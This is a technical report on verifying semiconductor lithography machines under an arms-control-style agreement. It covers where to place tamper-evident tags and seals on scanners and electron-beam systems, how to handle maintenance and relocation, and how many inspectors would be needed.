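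Suppliers must screen every material that goes into an EUV vacuum chamber, according to *EUV resist outgassing*. Molkenboer (2022), in *Ultra-clean vacuum, the right level at the right location*, adds that parts must withstand chemical cleaning and have surfaces that cleaners can reach. A rough resin patch that Sandia designed to break up under attack would almost certainly fail these requirements, so inspectors should not put this kind of tag inside the vacuum.

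Vapour can also damage the lenses of a DUV scanner. Semiconductor Digest reports that compounds containing silicon or phosphorus leave oxides that are difficult or impossible to remove from lenses and masks. The inspectorate should check its resin for both elements and keep silicone products, such as Sandia's Puck seal, well away from the optics.

### Light, fields, heat and vibration

A lamp that hardens resin could also expose the film on a wafer. Portable curing lamps commonly emit light between about 365 and 405 nanometres. Van Kampen lists 365 nanometres among the wavelengths that scanners have used, and Argonne National Laboratory has a machine that writes patterns with light at 375 and 405 nanometres. Films for 193-nanometre scanners are less sensitive to these wavelengths, but a plant may use several kinds of film in the same room.

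There seems to be no published limit on stray light in a lithography area, so inspectors would have to agree on one with the plant. An opaque hood over the lamp should solve the problem, especially if the operator first removes all wafers from the machine. The two-part epoxy would avoid the problem altogether.

Magnetic fields matter mainly for electron-beam systems. The field around such a system should ideally stay below 0.5 milligauss, roughly a thousandth of the Earth's field, according to *Identifying and overcoming the source of magnetic field interference* (2022), from the University of Queensland's Centre for Microscopy and Microanalysis. The centre had to install equipment to cancel interference at about 50 hertz, the frequency of Australian mains electricity. A Zeiss electron-microscope manual on ManualsHive also forbids mobile and cordless phones close to the instrument.

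A steady field does much less harm than a changing one. According to a Hitachi manual on ManualsOnline, a constant field of several tens of microtesla, similar to the Earth's, will not sway the beam. Hematite is weakly magnetic, but a small patch of it that never moves would probably have no effect. A tag reader with a camera, lamps and a computer is more likely to cause interference, so inspectors should use it only between jobs. They should never put electronic seals with radios near the column.

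Both machines are also sensitive to vibration and heat. One electron-beam system from the German company Raith requires a floor that moves at less than 1 micrometre a second at frequencies from 1.6 to 10 hertz, and less than 2 micrometres a second at higher frequencies, according to Daeil Systems' *RAITH PIONEER Two EBL and SEM DVIA-MB1000 Installation Report*. Sanding a running machine or docking a reader on it might well cause more vibration than that.

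For heat, DSPE (2008) gives figures for the measurement frame of an ASML scanner. The air above it typically varies by 0.02°C. Each square metre of the frame exchanges about 10 watts with the air for every degree of difference, and the upper surface has an area of about 2 square metres, so the heat reaching it varies by

10 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.4 watts.

A hardened tag on this frame adds no heat, but an inspector reading it beside the open scanner gives off around 100 watts, so the machine's temperature could need time to settle before production resumes.

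A loop seal made of taut wire between the base frame and the measurement frame would carry vibration past the air mounts. A slack fibre might be acceptable, since cables and hoses already cross the gap, but the manufacturer would have to approve it. It is safer to join only parts on the same side of the mounts.

### Four tests for a registered part

A good registered part should pass four tests:

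1. **The machine cannot work without it.** Otherwise the host can leave the part behind and use everything else.
2. **Engineers rarely replace it.** Each replacement breaks the link between the machine and its record, even when the reason is innocent.
3. **It is hard to duplicate.** If the host can quickly make another, it can build a second machine around the valuable parts of the first and leave inspectors a shell.
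4. **A reader can reach it without opening a clean or vacuum space.** Otherwise every inspection stops production and risks contamination.

The scanner parts that best satisfy the third test are deep inside the machine, so they fail the fourth. The main tag therefore has to go on a more accessible part, with seals linking that part to the ones inside.

### Applying the tests to a scanner

The projection optics are the most valuable part to track because a scanner cannot print without them and they are extremely hard to make. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* says that each EUV mirror has more than 100 layers and is smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. But inspectors can't reach the optics during production. In ASML's newest EUV machines, engineers can also swap individual mirrors, so a tag on the box around them would not identify the mirrors inside.

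The measurement frame, which holds the optics, is the next best choice. Its shape and stability make it hard to copy, though not as hard as a lens. Inspectors might fingerprint its surface, which adds no material, but they should plan to read the fingerprint only when the machine is already open or a seal has failed.

A tag on the base frame is much easier to read. The frame is also likely to last, since almost every lithography system ASML has shipped is still in use, according to ASML's *Our products*. Inspectors should be able to reach part of the frame behind an outer panel without exposing the optics, although they would need the manufacturer's drawings to find a suitable place. The frame is weak on the third test, because a country that can build a scanner can also build a spare frame, even though it has to be stiff and accurate.

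In an EUV scanner, the outside of the main vacuum vessel is a good alternative to the base frame. The scanner cannot run without the vessel, and a tag on the outer wall cannot release vapour into the vacuum. A capable metalworking firm could probably copy the vessel, so it needs the same seals as the base frame.

The stages are unsuitable for tags because any crumb that broke off on the mask stage would be next to the mask. Engineers can also remove the mask stage in the newest EUV model without taking out other parts, which makes the stage easier to move to another machine. Even the weaker resin could withstand the mask stage's acceleration. ASML's *Mechanics and mechatronics* describes the wafer accelerating at 5 times the acceleration of gravity and the mask at 15 times, so a one-gram tag on the mask stage would pull with only the weight of 15 grams.

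The light source is essential but too easy to separate from the rest of the scanner. Cymer and Gigaphoton both supply lasers for ASML's DUV scanners, according to an article on Issuu, so a laser is not tied to one scanner. An EUV source is much harder to make, but parts of it wear out. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* explains that the mirror that collects the source's light typically lasts well over a year before engineers replace it. A tag on the outside of the source would be a useful extra. If a country had far more frames and optics than working EUV sources, it might be worth registering the source separately.

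Electronics cabinets are easy to reach but also easy to duplicate, and a new computer may replace an old one without changing the machine's purpose. A cabinet is a good place for an electronic label if the label is kept away from sensitive equipment.

### Why outer panels are the worst place

An outer panel is the obvious place for a tag because it is flat, clean and easy to photograph, and nobody has to see inside the machine. The plant would probably agree to it readily.

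A technician can unscrew a tagged panel and fit it to another scanner of the same model. However strong its resin, the tag would remain intact and match its reference image, because nobody has removed it from the panel. The host could therefore send the original scanner to a secret plant and put its tagged panels on a replacement.

Sealing the panel to the frame would reveal whether someone had moved the panel, but engineers may need to open panels often, so the seal would create work and disputes. If inspectors are going to seal the frame anyway, they may as well put the tag on it. A number on the panel is still useful for finding the machine in a crowded plant, much as a car has both a number plate and a number stamped into its body.

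### Applying the tests to an electron-beam system

The column is the best part to register. It contains the lenses and deflectors that determine what the machine can write, and the machine is useless without it. Its outer wall is in ordinary air, so inspectors may be able to read a tag there without breaking the vacuum. But magnetic shielding may surround the column, and some models also have an enclosure. The main risk is interference with the beam, which is a reason to use a surface fingerprint taken while the machine is idle.

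The electron source is essential. In JEOL's systems it may be, for example, a lanthanum hexaboride crystal at 50 kilovolts or a coated tungsten emitter on a 100-kilovolt model. Engineers replace sources as they wear out, so inspectors should not tag the source or seal its access cover.

The chamber is easier to tag than the column because its outer wall has room for a resin patch. It also holds the stage and supports the column. But a good vacuum workshop could make a replacement chamber, so the chamber needs an inspector's seal connecting it to the column. The stage inside has to move precisely in a vacuum, which rules out a tag for much the same reasons as in a scanner.

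The vibration base is a poor place for a tag, even though it is heavy and easy to reach. Daeil Systems' *RAITH EBPG5150 E-Beam Lithography System DVIA-MB3000 Installation Report* describes technicians placing a modular vibration platform with its own serial number under a machine at Ohio State University. A host could leave such a platform behind and put another machine on it. Electronics racks have the same weakness here as on a scanner, but they affect how fast the machine writes, so inspectors should record them even if they don't tag them.

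The table summarises these choices. All the ratings are inferences, because nobody appears to have tested tags on these parts. The last column gives the published fact that most affects each rating, where there is one.

| Part | Needed to work | Rarely replaced | Hard to duplicate | Easy to read | Best use | Published support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scanner** | | | | | | |
| Base frame | Yes | Yes | Moderately | Yes, in places | Main tag | Nearly all ASML systems are still in use |
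| Measurement frame | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Backup fingerprint | Very sensitive to heat and vibration |
| Projection optics | Yes | Mostly | Very | No | Backup fingerprint and seal | EUV mirrors have over 100 layers |
| Stages | Yes | Uncertain | Yes | No | None | Accelerations of 5 g and 15 g |
| EUV vacuum vessel, outside | Yes | Yes | Moderately | Yes | Main tag | No tag material should go inside |
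| Light source | Yes | Varies | DUV moderately, EUV very | Yes | Extra tag | EUV collector mirror is a replaceable part |
| Electronics cabinets | Yes | No | No | Yes | Label | None found |
| Outer panels | No | Uncertain | No | Very | Label | None found |
| **Electron-beam system** | | | | | | |
| Column | Yes | Yes | Very | Usually | Fingerprint and seal | Sensitive to changing magnetic fields |
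| Electron source | Yes | No | Moderately | No | None | Several types available |
| Chamber, outside | Yes | Yes | Moderately | Yes | Main tag | None found |
| Stage | Yes | Uncertain | Yes | No | None | Position measured in steps below a nanometre |
| Vibration base | Usually | Uncertain | No | Yes | None | Available as a separate product |
| Electronics | Yes | No | Varies | Yes | Label | None found |

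### An example for an immersion scanner

Inspectors could register one of Aishengna's immersion scanners with three tags and at least two seals. This arrangement is inferred from the general design of scanners, and the details would depend on the model.

The main tag is a resin patch applied to bare metal on the base frame, close to a service door but outside the clean air around the wafers. The other two tags are surface fingerprints, one on the measurement frame and one on the metal housing of the projection lens. Inspectors take both fingerprints at the baseline inspection, while the machine is stopped, and normally do not check them again.

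One passive loop seal joins the lens housing to the measurement frame. Both parts are on the same side of the air mounts, so the loop does not carry vibration between the base frame and the measurement frame. The other seal joins the base frame to a structural cover that the host would have to remove before lifting out the lens. If the host could take the lens out through another opening, inspectors would have to seal that too, so a real machine might well need four seals.

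On an ordinary visit, inspectors read the tag on the base frame and check the outer seals. If all are in order, they can leave without opening the machine. If an outer seal has broken, they ask the plant to stop the scanner, then check the inner seal and the two fingerprints.

| What the host does between visits | What inspectors find |
|---|---|
| Replaces the whole scanner with one of the same model | The tag on the base frame is missing or wrong |
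| Moves the lens to a hidden scanner and fits another | An outer seal and the inner seal have broken, and the lens fingerprint is wrong |
| Moves the lens and measurement frame together | An outer seal has broken, and both fingerprints are wrong, even if the inner seal is intact |
| Moves the stages, laser or electronics | Nothing, unless the work broke a seal |
| Builds another lens and frame for an undeclared scanner | Nothing |

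The arrangement therefore protects the identity of the frames and lens, and leaves engineers free to maintain most other parts. A host could still use spare stages and a new laser to complete a second scanner, but it would also need another lens, which Aishengna, or whoever supplies its lenses, might be able to make. To limit that, an agreement would have to monitor lens production as well as finished scanners.

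EUV scanners would need a different version. Inspectors could tag the outside of each of the four main modules and put seals across the joints between them and on each port engineers use to remove mirrors. Tagging only one module would be risky because the modules are interchangeable. Van Schoot and colleagues report that five of the eight main parts of the newest model are shared with the previous generation, so a host could even take some parts from an older machine.

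### An example for an electron-beam system

A system with one column could use two tags and two seals. Inspectors put a resin tag on the outer wall of the chamber, as far from the column as practical, and fingerprint a patch of the column's housing. One loop seal passes through the joint between the column and the chamber, and the other through a joint in the column that engineers would have to open to change the lenses or deflectors. Inspectors leave the cover over the electron source unsealed.

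A Cobra-type seal with plastic fibres would suit both joints, because it has no long steel wire that could move and disturb the magnetic field. Its body would still need checking for magnetic parts. Inspectors should photograph the seal while the beam is off.

If the host replaced the whole machine, neither tag would match. If it moved the column to another chamber, the first seal would be broken and the fingerprint would be wrong, even though the chamber still had its original tag. Replacing the stage or electronics would leave all four devices intact.

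The second seal matters most for a machine that the host might convert into a multi-beam writer. The host could keep the original column housing but install parts that split one beam into many, which might let the machine pattern wafers much faster. A tag on the housing would still match, but a seal on the internal joint would show that someone had opened the column. Inspectors would need another way to find out what had changed, such as watching the machine write a test pattern.

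### Answering the host's objections

The host could reasonably object that a tag might damage a machine worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. To address this, both sides could test the materials before anyone brings them into the plant. They would divide one batch of resin and flakes, harden samples on the same metal as the frame, and send them to a laboratory they both trust.

Another patent on USPTO.report describes a suitable vapour test. The tester puts a component in a vacuum chamber, stimulates its surface with electrons, ions, light or plasma, and uses an instrument to identify the gases that come off. The tester then adds up the main peaks in the readings and compares the total with an agreed maximum. Involving an outside laboratory also has a partial precedent. *Studying the interaction of scanner materials with EUV-generated plasma* (Stodolna, Mechielsen and colleagues,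 2024) describes work by ASML and the Dutch research organisation TNO on how scanner materials behave in hydrogen plasma. However, they were partners with no reason to distrust each other's samples.

Laboratory tests would not settle every dispute about a working machine. If chip yields fell a week after the inspectors left, the plant might blame the tag, sincerely or not. Both sides should therefore measure the machine's performance before and after tagging. For an electron-beam system, they could repeat the survey that manufacturers require before installation. This survey covers floor vibration, magnetic fields, noise and temperature, according to Daeil Systems' *Electron Microscope Room Requirements*.

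Repeating ASML's mask test on an EUV scanner would take nearly six days at 220 wafers an hour. Being 95% confident that the rate is below one new particle per 10,000 wafers requires exposing about 30,000 wafers without finding any. The test would be worth doing on the first machine of each model, but probably not on every machine.

The other objection is secrecy. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) argue in *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that even people who take an EUV machine apart learn only a fraction of what they need to copy it, because much of the knowledge comes from years of testing and is not visible in the parts. If they are right, an inspector who sees part of a frame for an hour will learn very little about how to build a scanner.

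But a host may worry more about sanctions than about copying. Gilli and colleagues also argue that each of the machine's many components is a potential "point of leverage", and recommend that the United States and its allies concentrate controls on the ones that are hardest to replace. Aishengna reportedly depends on some imported Japanese components. Inspectors who saw the labels on these components could tell their governments which exports to block. Settings on a screen might also reveal how a plant makes its chips.

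The host could cover screens, labels and sensitive parts, leaving an opening around the tag. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets hosts shroud sensitive equipment during some inspections, but there seems to be no published example for a lithography machine. A shroud could also help a host cheat, for example by hiding that the visible metal is only a plate bolted to the real frame. At the baseline inspection, inspectors should therefore follow the surface far enough to see that it is part of the frame, and photograph its edges and welds. Shrouds at later inspections could cover more, because inspectors would only need to find the same place again.

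If the plant refuses to let outsiders touch the machine, its own technicians could apply the tag while inspectors watch. The technicians know the clean-room rules and already have approved tools. The inspectors would choose the exact spot, bring the resin and flakes in sealed packs, and take the reference images as soon as the tag hardened. No published trial seems to have tested this approach with resin tags.

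Inspectors would have to guard against an invisible coating on the metal that would later let the host peel off the tag in one piece. They could reduce the risk by choosing the spot at the last moment and supplying the cleaning materials. They could also have the technicians apply two tags side by side, then pull one off. If it crumbled, as it should, the other would probably be well attached. If it came off whole, the inspectors could clean the surface and start again before adding the machine to the register.

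## Servicing, upgrades and moves

A lithography machine would soon stop working without maintenance between inspections. Engineers clean and adjust it, replace worn parts and sometimes upgrade it, and its owner may eventually sell it. Some of this work breaks seals or removes tagged parts, so the inspectorate needs rules that allow honest maintenance without giving the host an excuse to swap parts.

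### What engineers do, and how often

Policy papers usually give a service interval of six months. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites one semiconductor manufacturing expert's estimate that ASML's tools need maintenance by the company about that often. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, gives the same interval for immersion scanners in China and may rely on the same expert. Both papers argue for cutting off this servicing, and their case is stronger if the machines need it often. Six months is reasonable only as a planning figure for a major service.

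Engineers do lighter work on the tools constantly. Gilli and colleagues write that an EUV scanner needs continuous calibration, and that ASML keeps about 10,000 support engineers in its customers' plants, working twelve-hour shifts day and night. One engineer reportedly found a fault by feeling a slight warp in a cooling hose. No inspectorate could require notice every time someone reaches into a machine, so tags and seals have to go in places that engineers rarely touch.

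The parts of an EUV light source wear out fastest. Fomenkov (2019), in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, reported that the device that fires the tin droplets ran for over 700 hours on average, or about a month. The mirror that collects the light lasted more than 100 billion pulses, which is 23 days of continuous firing at 50,000 pulses a second. By 2021 the mirror lost only 10% of its reflectivity over 200 billion pulses (46 days), according to Chen, in *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*. Later conference abstracts from SPIE, the optics society, describe progress towards a trillion pulses (231 days). Since a source does not fire all the time, this is consistent with Bits&Chips' more recent estimate that the mirror lasts well over a year.

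Replacing the mirror has also become quicker. It took 120 hours on an early EUV model and less than 8 on the 2019 model, which has one door for the mirror and another for servicing the vessel. Inspectors should leave both doors unsealed.

DUV lasers and electron-beam systems also have parts that wear out. The electrodes in a DUV laser's discharge chamber erode, so engineers replace the chamber from time to time. In an electron-beam system, a lanthanum hexaboride crystal typically lasts for months and a coated tungsten emitter for a year or more. Engineers can replace these parts without disturbing a tag on the frame or the vacuum chamber.

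New models need more attention than mature ones. ASML's newest EUV machines were available for work 84% of the time in July 2026 (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*). At that rate, a machine would be down 58 days a year. ASML's long-term goal of 93% would reduce this to 26 days. Aishengna's first scanners are likely to do worse, and its engineers will probably keep modifying them after delivery.

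Upgrades can change what a machine does without affecting its tag. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) describes a new collector module that helped an EUV model rated at 160 wafers an hour reach 185 in ASML's factory. If a host made a similar improvement to 25 scanners, it would gain about as much capacity as four extra machines would add, and every tag would still match. According to ASML's *Strategic report* (2026), the company also sells packages that turn older systems into improved models, so the model name in the register can go out of date too. The inspectorate should record each machine's output as well as its identity.

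Refurbishment is the most disruptive work but also the rarest. ASML refurbishes around 30 systems in a typical year, according to its *Revitalization through refurbishment*. Most belong to the PAS 5500 series, which dates from the early 1990s and still has about 1,800 machines in use. Workers take each PAS machine apart into modules, then clean, inspect, repair and reassemble them, according to ASML's *Refurbished systems*. A resin tag might not survive the cleaning.

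The table shows how these kinds of work would affect the tags and seals suggested earlier for an immersion scanner, with notes for the other machines. These effects are inferred, because nobody appears to have tagged a scanner and then serviced it.

| Work | How often | Main tag | Seals | Registered parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, adjustment, software | Continuously | No effect, if cleaners avoid it | No effect | Stay |
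| EUV light-source parts | From monthly to yearly or longer | No effect | No effect if source doors are unsealed | Stay |
| DUV laser parts | Varies | No effect | No effect | Stay |
| Electron source | Months to years | No effect | No effect if its cover is unsealed | Stay |
| Stage replacement | After a fault or for an upgrade | Equipment may hide it for a while | Outer seal may break | Stay |
| Lens or mirror replacement | Rarely | No effect | Outer and inner seals break | Lens or mirror leaves |
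| Performance upgrade | Every few years | New equipment may hide it | Depends on the parts | Usually stay |
| Refurbishment | Perhaps once or twice in a machine's life | May come off | All break | Come apart, and some may leave |
| Relocation | Rarely | Survives if packers protect it | Seals between modules break | Travel in separate crates |

### Planned work

Most major work is planned well in advance, so inspectors can usually attend anything that would open a seal or affect a registered part. The following procedure is a proposal, adapted from nuclear practice:

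1. **Notice.** The host gives 30 days' notice. It names the machine, the joints its engineers will open, the parts they expect to remove and the time they need.
2. **Reading before.** Inspectors read the main tag and check every seal before anyone picks up a tool. Without this step, the host could blame the planned work for damage it had done months earlier.
3. **Removal.** An inspector watches the registered part come out, or a camera records it without a break. The inspector checks the part's fingerprint while it is exposed.
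4. **Keeping the old part.** The old part goes into a sealed crate at the plant until both sides agree on what to do with it.
5. **New tag.** Inspectors tag or fingerprint the new part before the engineers cover it, and take the reference images.
6. **Reading after.** Once the engineers have finished, inspectors fit new seals and read all the accessible tags again, including those that nobody meant to disturb.
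7. **Linked entry.** The register records the old part, the new part, the date, the reason and the people present in a single entry, which both sides sign.

The host will probably object most to keeping the old part. In 2025 ASML reused 90% of the parts that came back from customers and its own factories, and its engineers build spare modules from parts they have repaired or taken from other machines. A used projection lens could be worth millions. A host would also need one to build an undeclared scanner, so inspectors have to keep track of it. If the maker wants to repair the lens, inspectors could register it as a separate item and check it again at the repair shop. If nobody wants it, they could watch the host destroy it. Inspectors don't need to do this for worn lasers, pumps or circuit boards.

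Sometimes only the tag needs replacing, for example because an upgrade will put a pump in front of it. Inspectors should apply the new tag while the old one is still in place, read both, and photograph them in one picture that also shows the surrounding metal. Then they can scrape off the old tag and take the pieces with them. If they removed the old tag first, only their memory would briefly connect the machine with its record.

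### When a production line has stopped

An immersion scanner that exposes 330 wafers an hour loses nearly 8,000 exposures for each day it stands idle. Inspectors might need several days to arrive, and a host that had to wait for them would soon regret the agreement. The plant should therefore be able to open a seal at once, on these conditions:

1. The plant tells the inspectorate before cutting the seal. It describes the fault and names the joint.
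2. A technician films the main tag, the seal and the joint with a camera that the inspectors left at the plant. The technician then cuts the wire, not the seal body, and puts the seal in a numbered bag.
3. The camera keeps recording during the repair. Every part that comes out stays in a marked area at the plant.
4. The technician closes the joint with an electronic seal from a small stock that the inspectors also left.
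5. Inspectors arrive within a week, examine the cut seal, the film and the old parts, and fit a seal of their own.

Nuclear inspectors have long let operators handle seals, within limits. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, the IAEA may let an operator apply a seal or remove one, but not both. The emergency procedure breaks this rule because the same technician cuts the old seal and closes the new one. No inspector sees the joint at the start or end of the repair.

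The nuclear industry may have to relax the rule too. Sweden plans to send spent fuel to an underground repository about once a day for decades, and inspectors could hardly attend every shipment. Finch, Chernikova and colleagues wrote in *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal* (2018) that operators would almost certainly have to both apply and remove the seals on transport casks, although this was not yet the practice. The JRC, the European Union's research centre, has developed a seal for this purpose, a bolt with an optical fibre inside and electronics that monitor the fibre.

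An inspectorate for scanners can be less strict than the IAEA about gaps in an item's history, because inspectors can stop a scanner and read the fingerprints on its lens and frame. They cannot check a fuel canister again once it is underground, so any gap in its history is permanent. After an emergency repair, the inspectorate should treat the joint as unverified until its staff have visited, because the temporary seal is evidence only about the time since the technician closed it.

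In such a gap, an inspectorate loses what Finch and colleagues call *continuity of knowledge*, meaning uninterrupted, authentic information about an item. If an inspector watches a repair, the inspectorate knows which lens came out, which went in and what else the engineers touched. A film shows only what was in front of the camera. If the broken seal was electronic, its log might show that the joint was open from 02:10 to 09:40. That is probably too short a time to exchange and align a projection lens, but long enough to replace many smaller parts.

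A later fingerprint check can show that the original lens is back in the machine, but not where it was in the meantime. If a passive seal broke at some unknown time in the previous six months, the host might have used the lens in a hidden scanner for much of that period, or lent it to engineers who wanted to copy it. Walford, Sonnier and Drayer (1990), who studied operator-handled seals for the UK Atomic Energy Authority and Sandia, warned of a similar "borrowing scenario", in which an operator borrows nuclear material to hide that some is missing elsewhere.

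A host could also invent emergencies. Inspectors can't always tell a real fault from a staged one, but they can track how many emergencies each tool has. If one scanner had three in a year and the others had none, the inspectorate could ask to attend all further work on it.

### Moving a machine

ASML's *Customer support* describes a relocation service that provides planning, engineers, tools and materials. ASML can also refurbish or upgrade the machine as part of the same project. Combining the jobs suits the customer but complicates inspection, because the machine's location, parts and performance could all change between one reading and the next. The host should finish any refurbishment or upgrade before the move, so that inspectors can check the machine in between.

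The nuclear rule works well for the move itself. Inspectors read the tags at the old plant, watch the packing and seal the crates. The operator may remove the seals when the crates arrive at the new plant, but never applies any.

Walford and colleagues found a way to cheat this arrangement with casks of nuclear material. A camera films the place where the cask arrives. The operator brings an identical but undeclared cask into view and pretends to unseal it. Out of view, other staff cut the real seal from the real cask, then quickly bring the seal into the scene. The film matches the seal's log, but the cask on film is the wrong one. A host could do the same with two crates, one containing the declared lens and the other a worn-out lens of the same model.

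One defence is to connect the electronic seal to the camera, so that the seal's number, date and time appear on the picture. Walford, Drayer and Sonnier, in *Some implications of the application or removal of agency seals*, report that a joint project had demonstrated such a link between a seal developed in Germany and an American camera system. This defence works only if the operator cannot connect a seal that is out of view.

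The other defence is a second identifier on the cask, which the operator has no reason to touch. This works better for a scanner, because its parts already have tags and fingerprints. Inspectors should visit after the crates arrive but before the engineers assemble the machine. The lens housing and measurement frame are then exposed, so the inspectors can check both fingerprints without stopping production. They can also replace the seals between modules as the engineers join the modules together.

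A machine may wait in its crates for months if the new plant isn't ready. *Containment and Surveillance* (2008), a chapter on nuclear safeguards, says that equipment must work without failure for as long as the inspector is away, for example three months. Seals and cameras for a crated scanner should have enough power and memory to last at least twice that long, in case construction is late.

### Relocation detectors

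Japanese makers of machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, discourage secret moves with detectors that prevent a machine from restarting after it has been moved. American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* reports that Mazak began fitting detectors to all its new machines to stop customers reselling the machines to buyers barred by American and Japanese export laws. A notice reproduced in the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) warns that strong vibration can also prevent a machine from restarting.

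DMG MORI's *Export Control* describes a stricter system based on satellite positioning. Before the company unlocks a machine, export control staff register the site's coordinates and the name of the employee being sent there. That employee measures the position on arrival, and the machine works only if it matches the registered coordinates, so a machine moved without authorisation stays locked.

Unlike tags and seals, these detectors prevent a stolen machine from running. But they work only if the owner doesn't control the maker. Aishengna belongs to the state that an inspectorate would be checking, so it could unlock its own scanners or build some without detectors. A determined host might also replace the control computer or feed the receiver a false satellite signal. The makers' pages give no results from attempts to defeat the systems.

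An inspectorate could borrow part of the idea by fixing a small motion recorder to the base frame under its own seal. The recorder would log any movement but would not be connected to the scanner's controls, since no plant would let foreign inspectors install a device that could shut down its production. It would detect a scanner that left and came back between visits, which a tag alone would miss. The Buddy Tag's designers had trouble distinguishing slow movement from ordinary vibration, but taking a scanner out of its building involves lifting, tilting and driving it, which should be easier to recognise.

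### When is it still the same machine?

The oldest machines in the industry have already had many parts replaced. ASML aims to keep the PAS 5500 series running until at least 2035, and has redesigned electronic components that suppliers no longer make. It also moves modules between machines, a practice that Circle Economy's *Extending the Lifespan of Semiconductor Equipment Through Module Upgrades and Remanufacturing* describes as "organ donation", and after enough of these transfers it is unclear which machine is which.

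Philosophers know this problem as the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one at a time. Thomas Hobbes added a second ship, built from the old planks, and asked which of the two was the original. An inspectorate doesn't need a deep answer. It needs a rule that gives one answer in every case and never lets two running machines share an entry. The following rule would do this for an immersion scanner:

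1. The base frame, measurement frame and projection lens are all registered parts, and each has its own record.
2. The machine keeps its entry after a change if at least two of the three parts it had at the last verified reading are still together.
3. If fewer than two are still together, the entry closes. Any machine that the host builds with the parts needs a new entry.
4. A registered part that leaves a machine stays on the register until inspectors see it destroyed or installed in another machine.

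Two machines can never both inherit the same entry when there are three parts, because each machine would need two of them. If there were only two parts, each machine could have one, and the host could argue that the entry belonged to whichever machine suited it.

Suppose scanner number 14 starts with base frame F1, measurement frame M1 and lens L1, and its owner rebuilds it over ten years.

| Year | Work | Base frame | Measurement frame | Lens | Entry |
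|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline inspection | F1 | M1 | L1 | 14 |
| 2 | New stages and laser | F1 | M1 | L1 | 14 |
| 4 | New lens | F1 | M1 | L2 | 14 |
| 7 | Refurbishment with a new measurement frame | F1 | M2 | L2 | 14 |
| 10 | New base frame after damage in a move | F2 | M2 | L2 | 14 |

By year 10, the scanner has none of its original registered parts but is still number 14, because two of the three stayed together at every step. If the host had kept F1, M1 and L1 and now built a scanner from them, it would be the equivalent of Hobbes's second ship. Under the rule, that scanner would be a new machine, even though all three of its parts are older than the ones in number 14. The host would have to declare it before running it, and inspectors would know from the part records that the host could build it.

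If the refurbishment in year 7 had replaced the lens and measurement frame together, only F1 would have remained, so entry 14 would have closed and a new one opened. An honest host with a limit of 25 scanners would lose nothing, because it would still have 25 open entries. The inspectorate would put the old lens and frame in sealed storage or watch the host destroy them.

A host might instead take scanner 14 apart and use new spares F2, M2 and L2 to make two machines.

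| First machine | Second machine | Which one is number 14? |
|---|---|---|
| F1, M1, L2 | F2, M2, L1 | The first |
| F1, M2, L2 | F2, M1, L1 | The second |

In both cases the other machine needs a new entry, and a host already at its limit would have broken the agreement. The second case shows the danger of relying on the base frame alone. The first machine might be in the original bay with the original tag on its frame, while the real number 14 runs somewhere else. Inspectors would miss this if they read only the main tag, but if they also checked the seals and fingerprints, they would find broken seals and then the wrong fingerprints.

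An electron-beam system has only two parts well suited to registration, the column and the chamber. If the two are separated, the registry entry should stay with the column, which is harder to make. ASML's EUV scanners separate into modules so easily that the rule might have to require three of the four main modules to stay together.

The rule covers only parts the inspectorate knows about, so an agreement would have to monitor lens production and also limit and register spare lenses. One spare for every ten scanners might be enough for repairs, but there is no public data on the reliability of Aishengna's lenses on which to base a number.

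### Inspector visits for 25 scanners

The estimate below assumes 25 immersion scanners in five plants, with two inspectors on each visit. Every scanner has a major service twice a year, following the expert cited by CNAS, for a total of 50 services a year. One service in five opens a seal or affects a registered part. Each year, one scanner in five has an emergency that breaks a seal, and one of the 25 moves. These fractions are guesses.

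| Reason for visit | Visits a year | Days on site per visit | Total days on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection, twice a year at each plant | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Planned work on sealed or registered parts | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Follow-up after an emergency | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Relocation, once for packing and once for arrival | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| **Total** | **27** | | **76** |

Adding two days of travel per visit brings the total to 130 days, or 260 person-days for a team of two. If an inspector can spend about 100 days a year in the field, the job needs three inspectors, plus office staff and cover for illness.

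The visits here average 4.8 days including travel, which seems realistic. The IAEA carried out 3,011 field verifications in one year, which took 13,612 days, or about 4.5 days each, according to figures published by the American Nuclear Society.

The result depends mainly on how often planned work breaks a seal. If all 50 services broke one, inspectors would make 67 visits a year and need 740 working days, or seven to eight people. The inspectorate could still afford this, given what the scanners cost, but the plants would have inspectors on site for more than three times as many days. Before fitting any seals, the inspectorate should therefore ask for each model's maintenance schedule and check it against the plant's service records. It could also save visits by asking plants to schedule planned work during routine inspections.

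The first year or two would probably be busier than estimated, since engineers would still be modifying Aishengna's machines. If most of the scanners were in one or two plants, stationing an inspector nearby might be cheaper than sending a team every few weeks. A resident inspector could also reach a stopped machine within hours, and the plant would seldom have to handle seals itself.

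## Judging a tag on a return visit

When inspectors return to a plant, they have to decide whether each machine is the one in the register. The tag reader gives them a match score. Hill and colleagues list several possible causes of a low score: a different tag, damage, deliberate alteration, operator error and an equipment fault. Inspectors need other checks to tell these causes apart.

### The order of checks

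In the basic routine described in Smartt's *Status of Non-Contact Handheld Imager for Reflective Particle Tags* (2014), an inspector attaches the reader, compares the tag's number and then its pattern with the record, and accepts or rejects the tag. On a scanner, these two comparisons would be part of a longer sequence.

| Check | Innocent reasons for failure | Serious reasons for failure |
|---|---|---|
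| 1. The machine is in the right place | Clerical error, or a move that the host reported late | Undeclared move, or substitution of the machine |
| 2. The tag has the right number | Worn label, misreading, or an inspector at the wrong machine | Substitution of the tag or the machine |
| 3. The tag's surface is intact | Wear, cleaning, or a knock during servicing | Attempted transfer or alteration |
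| 4. The pattern matches | Reader fault, poor alignment, wear or corrosion | Counterfeit tag, or substitution of the machine |
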